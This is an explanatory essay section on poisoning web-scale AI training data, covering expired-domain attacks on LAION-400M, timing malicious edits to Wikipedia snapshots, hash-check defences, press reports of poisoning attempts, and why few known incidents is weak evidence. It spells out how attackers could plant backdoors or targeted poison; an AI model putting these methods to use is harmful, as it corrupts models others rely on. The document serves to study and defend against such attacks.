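An attacker could have controlled about 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of the dataset's images and left the captions unchanged. In 60% of attempts, the trained model misclassified an image they had chosen. They also bought some of the expired domains, monitored requests to them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

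Wikipedia is open to a different attack because developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that editors revert soon afterwards. From past edits and snapshot times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expect that blocks on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below that figure. But an attacker would need far less than 6.5% if a few hundred documents are enough, as in the pretraining experiments. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

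Maintainers of six collections began publishing image hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. A hash check can catch a replaced image that any geometric filter would miss, because it does not depend on where the image lies relative to others, but it cannot show that the original image was sound.

A strict hash check would also reject a lot of clean data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million were presumably almost all harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode images. Three large collections released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed randomising the order in which a snapshot copies articles, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors can correct it.

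### Recorded incidents

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale data set. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a data set's release. Among the larger domains in CC-3M, they found one such domain, and its new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image. Those advertisements are corrupted points, but the owner was probably not trying to influence a model.

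About 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release. Researchers inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious, but a small attack could easily lie outside that sample.

More recent press reports contain evidence of attempts, but not of harm through training. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that reportedly tries to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. However, a chatbot can cite a page it finds through a web search while answering, even if it never trained on that page. The article also mentions attacks that hide instructions in a document the system reads, which do not involve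 training data.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who urge others to publish misleading material for future models to train on. Some artists already alter their images with a tool called Nightshade. These efforts are evidence of intent, but the article identifies no commercial model that the campaign has damaged.

None of these reports contains a confirmed case in which poisoned training data harmed a deployed system. They are not a systematic survey of incidents, so we cannot tell from them how rare such cases are.

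### Why few known cases is weak evidence

An investigator cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which training examples caused it, or whether any did. The model may have retrieved a false page, misread the question or made an error that clean data would also have produced. To show that particular training points were responsible, the investigator would have to find them, remove them and retrain the model. This takes a fraction of a second with the microcredit data, but with a large language model it means repeating an expensive training run on data that outsiders usually cannot inspect.

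The number of known cases depends on the chance of discovery as well as on the number of attacks. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the others, there would be about a 21% chance that all 30 of 30 attacks went unnoticed. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the probability that all 30 went unnoticed would be less than one in a billion.

Some kinds of attack are probably much easier to discover than others. Routine accuracy checks would expose a severe indiscriminate attack, so the lack of reports is some evidence that such attacks on major systems are rare. It is much weaker evidence that backdoors and targeted attacks are rare.

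Developers could estimate how often they catch poisoned data by planting harmless, secretly marked examples in their own training data and counting how many their filters and reviewers find. The result would apply only to poison that resembles the planted examples, but without some such measurement nobody can estimate the true number of incidents from the number of known ones.
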